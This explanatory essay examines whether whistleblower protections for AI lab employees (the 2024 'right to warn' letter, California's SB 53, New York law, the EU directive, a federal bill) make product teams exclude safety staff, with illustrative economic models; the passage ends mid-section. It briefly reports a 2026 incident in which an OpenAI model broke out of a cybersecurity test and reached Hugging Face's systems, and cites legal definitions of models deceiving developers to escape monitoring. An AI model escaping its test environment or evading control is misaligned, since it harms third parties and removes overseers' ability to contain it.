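# Whether protections for employees who raise safety concerns affect internal AI safety work

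## The dispute over a right to warn, and why it concerns safety staff

Whistleblower protections are laws or company policies that forbid employers from punishing employees for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The AI industry began to argue publicly about them in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of their employers' technology. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, responded that such a right would damage the safety work that the signatories wanted to support. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they might later disclose what they heard.

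Whether he was right depends on how people behave when a colleague gains protection for talking, and nobody appears to have measured that inside an AI company. The 2024 exchange consists of predictions and personal experience from people who know the labs well and have a stake in the answer.

### What safety staff do before a launch

Safety staff are employees who work to find, measure or reduce the risks of an AI system. They include evaluators, who test what a model can do; alignment researchers, who study whether a model does what its developers intend; and policy reviewers. Much of their work informs the launch decision, which is whether, when and with what safeguards to release a model or product.

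OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one such procedure. It covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before the company releases a covered model, automated tests measure its abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in speeding up AI research. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for example by giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, and can request further study before deciding. If the model is over the threshold, a Safeguards Report also lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk.

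The panel can then only make a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without the panel, which in OpenAI's word cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and, according to OpenAI (2025), delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

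Safety staff advise the people who make decisions, and the quality of their advice depends on what they know and when they learn it. They need to test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its strongest settings and with the best available software around it, which is hard to arrange without help from the people who build the model. The framework also applies to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further on their own data, but safety staff cannot review a change unless someone tells them about it. A rule can force a product team to submit a report before launch, but it can hardly force a product manager to mention a risky feature months earlier, when it is still easy to change.

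Safety staff also need colleagues to give them time to do their work. Fortune (2024), citing sources familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch.

### The exit agreements and the letter

The letter followed a scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the ban extended to criticism based on publicly known facts.

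Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that he risked losing equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, or $1.7 to $2 million by press estimates. After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual.

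That left the confidentiality agreements that employees sign on joining, and these were the main target of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, among them all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, while confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, in their view, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many AI risks break no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

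1. The company will not make or enforce agreements against criticising it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise risk concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
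4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Retaliation here means any punishment for raising a concern, from dismissal to the quiet loss of duties, access or invitations. How much the third principle differs from the fourth depends on what counts as confidential. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including what people say in internal discussions. Trade secrets are the narrower part that would help a competitor copy the system. If staff openly said inside a company that they did not care whether its AI made fair decisions, the third principle would let an employee repeat that in public, because it reveals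 nothing about the technology. The fourth principle covers all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets.

The signatories also accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should raise concerns through it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The text does not specify who would judge whether a process is adequate or has failed.

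### Achiam's objection

Most of the argument took place on Twitter, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected it in *OpenAI #8*, a long commentary on that month's events at the company. Achiam began by conceding that he found the spirit of the letter sensible and that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. He would have been satisfied if the letter had asked only for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

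He objected first that the policy left disclosure to the employee's own judgment, which he read as "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He added that even well-meant disclosures can be dangerous; instructions for getting round a model's safeguards would be an obvious example. He also thought the letter threatened what he called a delicate trust equilibrium, in which employees of the leading labs had for years talked publicly about AI catastrophe, with their leaders' support, on the condition that they kept company secrets. Finally, he wrote, "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings" if you announce that you will scuttle their launch, or criticize it afterwards, whenever you feel morally obliged to.

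"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, because their fourth principle had conditions. But Achiam's concern about judgement was reasonable, since the signatories named no arbiter and the employee would often decide that the process had failed. Employees would also have been free to go public immediately at any company that lacked the full process. According to AIWI, OpenAI had run an anonymous internal hotline since April 2024, but this met only part of the demand, which also included regulators and an independent body.

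Mowshowitz doubted the claim about trust and questioned whether keeping secrets was really the only red line at OpenAI. His commentary opens with the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher there, which suggests it was not. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending its board a memo about poor security, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The official reason for the firing was a leak. This is only Aschenbrenner's account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for a report that went only to its own directors.

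Testimony from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also supports Achiam's side. She said that having signed an exit agreement had probably affected her behaviour because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed, so that labs could trust her with confidential information. She was not worried about the money. She also listed informal ways in which labs can discourage critics, such as being a little less keen to work with them. Her account doesn't show whether a lab would have shut her out.

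The prediction about meetings combines two fears a product manager may have, that a safety colleague will stop the launch and that the colleague will talk about it afterwards. Whistleblower protection mainly affects the second fear. Arguing against a launch inside the company is part of what OpenAI's framework requires of safety reviewers, whatever the law says about disclosure. The fourth principle would also have covered all employees, including product staff, so shutting out safety staff in particular makes sense only if colleagues think, as they may well do, that safety staff are more likely than others to talk.

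### The replies

Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, without being asked, to hear her ethical concerns. She said they did so "knowing it could scuttle or delay the launch", because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic has an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy, which she thought was good.

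Her reply is good evidence that someone known for blocking launches can still get invitations, at least if they are a respected person at a company with a strong interest in safety, as she was. It is much weaker evidence about the fear of leaks to the press. Nothing in her account suggests that her colleagues expected her to take what she heard to a newspaper, and their trust in her may depend partly on their confidence that she wouldn't. Achiam could therefore accept her account and still object to the fourth principle.

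The signatories defended that principle as a threat that companies could easily avoid. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, both argued that the aim was to get companies to build a reporting process that people would actually use. Companies have little reason to do so if they face no consequence for a bad process. Saunders wrote that employees should never need to go public if the other processes are fair and responsive. He gave the example of Eve, who reports a concern anonymously under a policy that promises an answer within 30 days. When no answer comes, she speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. The principle would not have covered her if she had skipped the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property.

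If the company hasn't replied after 30 days, anyone can check that. The case is harder if the company replies on day 20 with reasons that Eve thinks are bad. Saunders would also have companies refrain from retaliating against an employee who goes public claiming that the process has failed, so Eve would decide whether it had failed. A product manager deciding whether to invite her to a meeting would think more about a disputed reply than about no reply.

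Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher who signed, argued that AI companies mostly offer voluntary commitments on safety and that the public has no good way to tell whether they keep them. He praised the Preparedness Framework as well drafted, but pointed out that a team under commercial pressure might get too little time to carry it out and would have nobody to tell except the company. Ziegler made a similar remark to CNN, which AIWI quotes, and asked for a culture in which employees can speak out "in targeted ways". Both men described a harm that already exists when staff keep quiet, but their points do not answer the claim that product teams would respond by sharing less.

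Mowshowitz took a position in between. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he seemed to doubt that companies would find the third easy. In his view the fourth went too far, though not as badly as Achiam feared. He did not believe that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. Still, he thought it reasonable to ask companies, at a minimum, not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm. He also thought that an employee who faces a grave enough danger should break confidence anyway and accept the consequences. That is a moral claim, and whether it is right does not depend on any effect on meetings. He said bluntly that a company should want Askell in the room precisely so that she can stop a launch that needs stopping.

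### Who receives the report

Much of the disagreement depends on who would hear the concern. Reporting it through an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, keeps the information inside the company, so Achiam's arguments about secrecy do not apply. A product lead may still resent a colleague who goes over her head.

Reports to public authorities are harder to classify, because the information leaves the company but goes to officials rather than into the news, where competitors could read it. Mowshowitz wanted a regulator who could take such information in confidence. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers internally or to the appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not cover disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups, and they call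 these limits sensible because a broader law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. Product staff might still fear an official inquiry and guard what they say.

The objection applies at full strength only to public disclosure of confidential information, so evidence about one kind of protection is weak evidence about another. If hotlines turned out to have no effect on who gets invited to meetings, we would still know little about the effects of the fourth principle.

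### Two effects and how to measure them

Achiam predicts that product staff will withhold information or invitations from safety staff because safety staff might disclose what they learn (the exclusion effect). The signatories hope that protection will make safety staff less afraid of punishment, so that they may raise more concerns inside the company, or raise them earlier (the speaking-up effect). Both effects could occur at a company in the same month, and the balance between them matters for its launch decisions.

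Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep his freedom to criticise, so a rule against retaliation would have made him little more likely to talk. Protection makes the most difference to people who would speak up only if they weren't under threat. Because it would make these people more likely to speak up, it would also give their colleagues a new reason to be careful around them.

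Calendars and access records could provide evidence of exclusion by showing which meetings safety staff attend, how early in a project they attend them, and which documents they see and when. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the panel's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If those limits were extended to cover more information soon after a disclosure, that would also suggest exclusion. The natural measure of the speaking-up effect is the number and timing of concerns raised through internal channels, but a fall in that number could mean that staff have fewer worries or that they no longer see enough to worry about.

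The number of days available for testing is easy to count but hard to interpret, because commercial haste or better tools can shorten a review even when nobody fears a leak. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It also cited the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, who said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".

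Changes to launches are the measure closest to the purpose of safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests of Astra, a model then in preparation, the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that by 1 September further tests had put the model at the critical level, the first to reach it, and that the company required stronger safeguards for release. The evaluators' findings clearly influenced that decision. But a count of delayed or altered launches would miss every problem that a product team fixed early because a member of the safety staff was present.

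A convincing study would compare such records before and after a change in protection, and compare employees the change covered with similar employees it did not. Asking safety staff would not be enough, because people seldom know about meetings they weren't invited to. Product staff know about those meetings, and companies have the calendars that record them.

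## What laws and company policies protect

In December 2026, a safety researcher in California can report certain safety concerns to the state's attorney general and sue her employer if it punishes her for doing so. She has no comparable protection if she takes the same concerns to a newspaper. Most American laws and bills on the subject likewise protect reports to managers and officials, where Achiam's objection is weaker, but not public disclosures. The European Union protects some people who publish confidential information, under strict conditions.

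Legal texts and company policies are evidence about incentives. For example, they show what a product manager has reason to fear if a colleague raises a safety concern, but not whether she acts on that fear.

| Rule | People | Concerns | Recipients | Public disclosure of confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's AI transparency act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, safety colleagues with authority to act | Not protected |
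| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Protected under conditions |
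| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and, by most accounts, contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses | Company channels and officials | Not protected |
| OpenAI, Raising Concerns Policy (2024) | Staff | Breaches of law or company policy | Managers, hotline, government agencies | No general permission |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Staff | Breaches of that policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases directors | Criticism allowed, but no permission to reveal secrets |
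| Google, code of conduct | Google's workers | Breaches of law, the code or company policy | Managers, helpline | No general permission |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Employees | Imminent threats to public safety | Government agencies | No general permission |

### California protects people by job

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its special whistleblower protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injuries after someone steals a model, deaths after a developer loses control of one, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.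 Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities clearly fit the definition. A policy reviewer who works on bias or the mental health of teenage users probably does not, although most people would consider her part of the safety staff.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

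- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or extortion if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Harm that builds up across thousands of separate conversations would probably fail the single-incident test.

The employee can also report a breach of the state's AI transparency act, which is part of the same bill, even if she does not foresee any deaths. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. She may therefore report a company that skips tests its framework promised to run before release.

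A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A product manager from another team is usually none of these. If an evaluator warns a launch meeting that a model is dangerous, whether her warning is a protected disclosure may depend on whether her own manager attends.

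The public cannot use the state's records law to obtain an employee's report to the attorney general. The attorney general may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A product team therefore has little reason to fear that a competitor will read the report, though it may well fear an investigation.

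Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Saunders's imaginary employee Eve would now get an update within about a month. But the company could tell her only that nothing had changed, and SB 53 would not protect her if she then called a journalist. A quarter is also far longer than OpenAI reportedly gave its staff to test GPT-4o. Still, this part of the law seems the most likely to encourage people to speak up without making their colleagues wary, because the information stays inside the company.

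### What a job-based rule does to invitations

Suppose an evaluator and a product engineer hear in a meeting that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and that the company plans to release it anyway, which would break no rule. SB 53 protects the evaluator if she tells the attorney general. The engineer must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53's extra protection covers the people Achiam expected product teams to avoid, and it gives a manager who wants to keep the matter from the state slightly more reason to leave out the evaluator than the engineer.

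The extra reason is small, though, because the California Legislature left other employees free to use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the transparency act, including breaches of a company's own framework. The evaluator has an advantage only when reporting catastrophic dangers that break no rule. SB 53 does not protect the evaluator or the other employees for talking to the press.

Because protection depends on an employee's job, a company could also try to limit who is covered by putting a handful of people in charge of critical risks and describing everyone else's work as quality testing or security. The legislature did not specify whether a part-time duty makes someone "responsible", so people at the edge of the definition cannot be sure they are covered until a court rules. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by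 sending a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. Only the individual notices would show whom the company considers covered.

The rule could also bring some information to safety staff, because a worried engineer without protection has a reason to confide in an evaluator who has it.

Because SB 53 has covered some employees and not others since January 2026, researchers could compare the two groups' meeting invitations before and after that date. The comparison would be rough, since evaluators and engineers do different work and a new model can change everyone's schedule. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual anonymized summary of covered employees' reports. It will show whether employees report concerns outside the company, but it won't include concerns that a manager resolved quickly.

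### New York invites everyone to report

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees, whatever their job title, who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) singles out New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of legal violations. The law also protects an employee who objects to the dangerous activity or refuses to take part, so an evaluator who argues against a launch has a stronger claim to protection there than under SB 53. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to officials, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. That gives the company a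 chance to fix the problem first, which should make her colleagues less wary of her.

In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the appeal was open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and named no company. Workers can report anonymously through an online portal. James's office can already pursue breaches of data-security and other laws. From 1 January 2027 it can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and quickly report incidents. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) reported that James set up a unit in November to protect New Yorkers from harms of AI.

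An anonymous portal protects an employee's identity well when two hundred people know the fact being reported. If only six people know it, the other five can guess who reported it. A company that shrinks its launch meetings for fear of disclosure therefore makes anonymous reporting riskier for those who still attend.

### Europe sometimes protects going public

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It protects them when they report a breach, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach.

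A worker may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. She may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted appropriately in time, normally within three months. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little. If she meets these conditions and reasonably believes she must reveal confidential information to expose the breach, she is not liable for revealing it. This protection can extend to trade secrets.

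That is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. The main difference is that a court can decide afterwards whether the worker's belief was reasonable, whereas the letter named no one to judge this. This gives a company some reassurance, but it is little help to a product manager who has to decide whom to invite before any court has ruled.

Achiam's objection is therefore stronger in Paris or Dublin than in San Francisco. If he is right, a company's product teams are likely to be more guarded with safety colleagues in the EU than with those in the US, at least on matters that the AI Act governs. The comparison would be small, however, because the leading developers make few of their launch decisions in the EU.

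### The federal bill and its danger standard

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would define an "AI violation" to include any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the second provision the bill's most important feature because a whistleblower would not have to point to any broken law. The bill would also protect warnings about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

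Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. They also note that federal law has applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen first. They consider the standard considerably broader than SB 53, which they say protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Their description omits SB 53's protection for reports that a company has breached the transparency act or its own framework. They are right about dangers where the company has broken no rule. In those cases, a risk of ten deaths could count under the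 federal bill but not under SB 53.

The wording leaves some doubt about when protection begins. The violation is the failure to respond to a danger, so a company could argue that it had not committed one while it was still reviewing the concern. That reading would encourage employees to wait for the internal review to finish, but it might also leave early warnings unprotected when a product team can most easily act on them.

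The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and employers could not make her waive these rights or accept forced arbitration, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. AIWI supports the bill but wants Congress to protect public disclosure too, when reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That change would bring American law close to the European model, and Achiam's objection would then apply in full.

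Five other senators joined Grassley in sponsoring the bill, which went to the Senate's health and labor committee, according to the U.S. Senate record. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the original bill, lists them as already covered. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the amendment was one of hundreds that senators submitted and left "to lie on the table", available for a later vote.

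On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill. It drew on the version the committee approved on 16 June, before Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, and the version the House passed in July. Unless the House version contained similar language, negotiators would have had to add the whistleblower protections themselves. The committee's announcement does not mention the protections, and even if the bill includes them, they were not yet law on that date.

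Another federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would make leading state rules against retaliation national. It would also restrict state legislation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so safety staff in California could gain or lose protection depending on the final wording.

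### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Staff can go to managers or use an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate and acknowledges their right to contact government agencies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can use the same policy to report that the company is breaking the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. An evaluator could therefore complain if her test results never reached the Safety Advisory Group. Her complaint would be weaker if the group saw her results and the chief executive overruled the group, because the framework allows that.

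Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to report that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. This last promise resembles the letter's first principle, but it protects only criticism and does not cover disclosing confidential information.

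Google's general code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind's staff and forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, company policies or the law. The code was not written with AI risk in mind, and a researcher who thinks a legal launch is reckless has no obvious breach to report. By contrast, xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework briefly mentions protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That suits emergencies, but much of a safety reviewer's work concerns dangers that are months away.

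Mowshowitz's doubts about such promises apply here, but SB 53 sets a legal minimum for covered employees in California whatever a company writes.

### Whether a missing invitation counts as retaliation

None of these laws gives an individual employee a right to attend a launch meeting, though SB 53 indirectly comes close. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". If the developer skips that review, only the attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer chooses the procedure, so it could comply by holding a formal review in the final week while leaving safety staff out of every earlier conversation.

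Some voluntary commitments concern access to information more directly. Signatories of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the people who manage severe risks adequate resources, including access to information. Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy to share summaries of its main risk reports with staff, and fuller versions with a smaller group who could spot technical problems. An employee could point to these promises when asking for a document.

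Whether she could treat her exclusion as retaliation depends first on how much it harms her. California's legislators did not define retaliation in SB 53. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, refers to "retaliatory adverse employment actions". In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), a discrimination case, California's supreme court held that an adverse employment action must materially affect the terms or conditions of a job. This can include treatment reasonably likely to damage someone's performance or prospects, but not minor slights. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), reasoning that failing to invite an employee to lunch is normally trivial, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that matters for her career might deter a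 reasonable person from complaining.

By that reasoning, an evaluator who loses access to every launch review after she files a report has a plausible claim, because she can't do her job without them. Missing one meeting would rarely be enough. The text of the European directive is broader, since it defines retaliation to include omissions as well as acts and lists ostracism as an example.

She would also have to connect the exclusion to her report, but SB 53 requires her to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have excluded her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. Such an order could in principle restore her access, which would help an excluded evaluator more than the federal bill's double back pay, because she has lost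 no pay.

The exclusion Achiam predicted is harder to challenge because it happens before anyone has reported anything. SB 53 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information, but a product manager who quietly stops inviting evaluators to meetings because one of them might talk someday is not responding to a disclosure. California's older statute, Section 1102.5, also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes that an employee "may disclose" a legal violation to the authorities or to a manager. An evaluator could try to use it, but she would first have to find out that the meetings were taking place, then show serious harm to her job and provide evidence of why the manager excluded her.

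## Economic models of sharing information with people who may disclose it

A product manager who quietly stops inviting safety staff to meetings runs little legal risk, so his decision depends mainly on what he expects to gain or lose by talking to them. Economists study such decisions with formal models, in which they specify what each person wants and knows and then work out what each would do. These models show that the exclusion Achiam predicted could be a sensible response to stronger protection, and under what conditions. They cannot show how often those conditions hold inside an AI company, and the published models concern boards, government agencies, courts and ordinary firms.

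### A product lead decides whether to consult

The following example uses invented numbers. A product lead can ask a safety reviewer to look at a feature before launch. There is a 10% chance that she would catch a fault that would otherwise cost the company $50 million, so her advice is worth $5 million on average. There is also a 2% chance that she would disclose something she learned, which would cost the company $100 million. The average cost of disclosure is therefore $2 million, less than her advice is worth, so the lead consults her.

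Then a new law protects the reviewer from punishment, and the chance of disclosure rises to 6%. The expected cost is now $6 million, which is more than her advice is worth, so the lead launches without consulting her. He could make this choice without disliking her or having anything scandalous to hide.

But protection may also make the reviewer more candid, perhaps because she used to soften her warnings for fear of losing her job. If her candor raises the chance of catching the fault to 15%, her advice is worth $7.5 million and the lead consults her again.

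Launching without a review may also be risky, because an engineer could reveal that the lead skipped it. Suppose there is a 3% chance of this, at the same cost of $100 million. Skipping the review then leaves the company $3 million worse off on average, while consulting the reviewer leaves it only $1 million worse off, even if she is no more candid than before, so the lead consults her.

| Situation | Value of her advice | Expected cost of disclosure if he consults | Expected cost of exposure if he does not | Decision |
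|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5m | $2m | $0 | Consult |
| Protection | $5m | $6m | $0 | Skip |
| Protection, more candid reviewer | $7.5m | $6m | $0 | Consult |
| Protection, skipping may come out | $5m | $6m | $3m | Consult |

The general rule is short. Let q be the chance that the reviewer catches a fault costing L. Let d be the chance of a disclosure if the lead consults her and s the chance if he does not, each costing C. He consults her when

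qL > (d − s)C.

The lead therefore cares about how much consulting adds to the risk of disclosure. With the figures above, he would stop consulting once the disclosure risk reached 5% if nobody would notice a skipped review, but only once it reached 8% if there were a 3% chance that somebody would reveal the skipped review. This is a reason to prefer laws that protect everyone. New York's law covers both the reviewer and the engineer who sees that the lead skipped the review, so it could raise s along with d. California's extra protection for staff responsible for catastrophic risks mainly raises d.

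So far the example has treated disclosure as an accident that might follow any conversation, but the signatories of the 2024 letter had in mind an employee who goes public only after the company ignores her. Suppose the reviewer gives a serious warning in one launch out of ten, is always right, and discloses only if the lead ignores the warning. A lead who acts on every warning faces no risk of disclosure. A lead who ignores half of them, because delays are expensive, faces a 5% chance of disclosure per launch, with an expected cost of $5 million. He also gets only half the value of her advice, $2.5 million, so he would rather not ask.

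On these assumptions, protection drives away the leads who were least likely to listen. But real reviewers are sometimes wrong. A lead who intends to listen may still expect to reject a warning he considers mistaken, and he can't be sure the reviewer will accept his reasons.

The $1 million that the company saves on average by skipping the review in this example also counts only the company's losses. If the same fault would do $500 million of damage to people outside the company, skipping the review also removes a 10% chance of preventing that damage, which is worth $50 million to the public.

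### Telling less to a tougher monitor

Economists found a similar trade-off in company boards, which advise the chief executive and monitor him. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, assume that he knows things the board doesn't and can choose whether to share them. Sharing them gets him better advice but also lets the board monitor him more intensively. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he may tell it less. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be the better choice.

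If the same holds for launches, a reviewer with a reputation for stopping them will hear about fewer of them. In Adams and Ferreira's model, however, directors use what they learn inside the company, and nobody leaks it. The model therefore supports Achiam's prediction about staff who might stop a launch, which is the part that whistleblower protection affects least. Askell's experience at Anthropic suggests that a reviewer's advice can be valuable enough for colleagues to accept the risk that the reviewer will stop their launch.

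Choosing friendlier reviewers would be a poor remedy if they heard about every problem but never objected. In *Biased Boards*, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016) find that a board somewhat friendly to the chief executive is best if he knows much more than it does and it cannot commit in advance to how it will deal with him. If the board can commit, one that leans against his preferences is best.

Safety staff might also remain tough and still be told a lot if they could commit to a procedure, such as taking a concern to the board and waiting for an answer before telling anyone else. But the law limits which promises they can make. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employer could not have a reviewer waive her right to go to officials, so a product lead could not rely on her promise not to do so. A promise not to give confidential information to the press, which is the disclosure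 Achiam feared most, would be easier to enforce.

### A manager who finds a defect

Lin Nan of Purdue University and Ronghuo Zheng of the University of Texas at Austin built the published model closest to Achiam's prediction. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* explains that a manager in their model discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who can then either fix it or report it to a regulator for a reward.

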